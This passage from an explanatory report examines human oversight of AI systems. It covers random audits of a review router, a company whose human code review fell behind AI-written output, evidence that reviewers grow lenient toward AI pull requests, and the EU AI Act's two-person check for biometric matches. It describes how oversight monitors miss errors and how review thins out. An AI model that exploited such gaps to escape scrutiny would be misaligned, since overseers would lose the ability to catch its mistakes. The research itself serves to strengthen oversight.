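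Ordinary records may not reveal the router's mistakes, because nobody examines the work it classifies as safe. A *random audit* solves this by putting a random sample of that work through the full review. If auditors instead chose cases that looked suspicious, they would learn little about the rest. It also helps if reviewers don't know which cases are audits. The audit can take place after release, so it need not delay the work.

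As with a release rule, an organisation needs to audit 299 cases and find no serious errors to be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below 1%. If the auditors catch only 70% of serious errors, it needs to audit 427. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes almost 3,000 audits, even with perfect auditors.

Random audits are good at finding a router that often makes mistakes but poor at ruling out a rare disaster. Where a single error could do irreversible harm, a fixed rule that always requires full review is safer than relying on a low predicted risk. Adams and colleagues describe how Meta monitors reverts and incidents, which finds only the errors that cause visible trouble, but they don't mention random audits.

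### A company where human review fell behind

Many organisations are reducing human review because they have too much code to read, whether or not they have a good way of sorting it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. They had roughly doubled it by the tenth month, by which time the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

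The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total was also much larger, roughly nine times as many changes went without human review. Both before and after, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment. They may have read those changes carefully, but the approvals alone don't show whether they did.

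Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the seven days after an AI-written change, but no more than expected from how busy they were. They also opened more new features, which served as the control, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points (p = 0.78).

These figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they don't show whether quality held. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, so a company that approves changes more easily can merge more bad ones. Here the rate fell by six points, which could mean worse code, more abandoned experiments or something else. Reverts count only the errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo. The share of changes reverted can also fall when the total grows quickly, because nobody has yet found the faults in the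 newest code. He and his colleagues had no data on incidents, undiscovered defects or how hard the code will be to maintain.

The study also doesn't show whether the changes that skipped human review were the less risky ones. If they were, the company may have lost little. Among the changes that did get a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge, so the company kept up by sending fewer changes to careful review rather than by making that review faster.

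Public projects vary more. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, and AI agents alone reviewed another 23%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in 332 active repositories, the human review rate was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for other changes. There was no consistent gap when the researchers weighted the data by contributor.

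### Does an AI's approval make people check less?

Human and AI reviewers could catch many errors together if each worked as carefully as they would alone. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the best AI code reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. People had found half of the bugs before release, and the two sets of findings together cover 82.1%. The researchers deliberately took half of their bugs from those that people had caught in review and half from those they had missed, so the 50% is not a measured human detection rate. People and AI also made their findings separately, so the real total will be lower if people read less carefully once an AI has approved the code.

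Reviewers seem to grow more lenient towards AI-written code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

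The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was reasonable. Yu and colleagues think habit is a more likely explanation because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But an approval normally needs fewer comments than a rejection, so reviewers would comment less under either explanation. Other evidence points the opposite way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

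Experiments give better evidence of how an AI's opinion affects a reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite one in which expert programmers saw AI-written reviews. The experts found more minor problems but no additional serious ones and saved no time, apparently because the AI's comments drew their attention to the wrong places. In the safety study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw an AI's suggested answers corrected far fewer of its mistakes.

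An earlier approval doesn't always have this effect. The English radiologists were influenced by a colleague's alarm but not by a colleague's all-clear. None of these studies isolates the effect of an AI's approval on a person reviewing code, so nobody knows how large it is.

Two designs have protected independent judgment fairly well in other fields. One hides the AI's verdict until the person has recorded their own, as ScreenTrustCAD did with its radiologists. The other shows people evidence without a conclusion, as in the Google DeepMind study, where search results and quotations helped people without making them worse at correcting the AI.

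When the AI's findings are hidden, reviewers spend time rediscovering problems it has already found. A company could limit this by hiding the findings for only a random sample of changes. Comparing how many serious errors reviewers find with and without them would measure the effect that the published experiments leave uncertain. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone recheck the work after a long run of approvals. Both ideas take little effort, but their study didn't test either.

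### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a second human check for one high-risk use of AI, remote biometric identification. This includes comparing a face in camera footage with a database to find out who the person is. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

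The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. There is also a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate. This could remove the second check in some of the cases where a wrong match does the most harm, such as an arrest.

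The requirement does not apply yet. Amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for this category of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

Both verifiers must confirm a match, so either can block it. This protects innocent people but also rejects more correct matches. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because the system selected the face for its resemblance to the one in the footage, and that resemblance can mislead them both.

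The word "separately" suggests that the second person should do more than countersign. But the Act doesn't specify whether that person may see the first one's verdict, and its recitals allow the system's operator to be one of the two. An organisation could therefore meet the Act's wording with a check much like the primed checks in the children's hospital, where the second nurse had usually heard the first nurse's answer. To get the full benefit of a second person, it would need to have each one compare the images alone and record a decision before seeing the other's.
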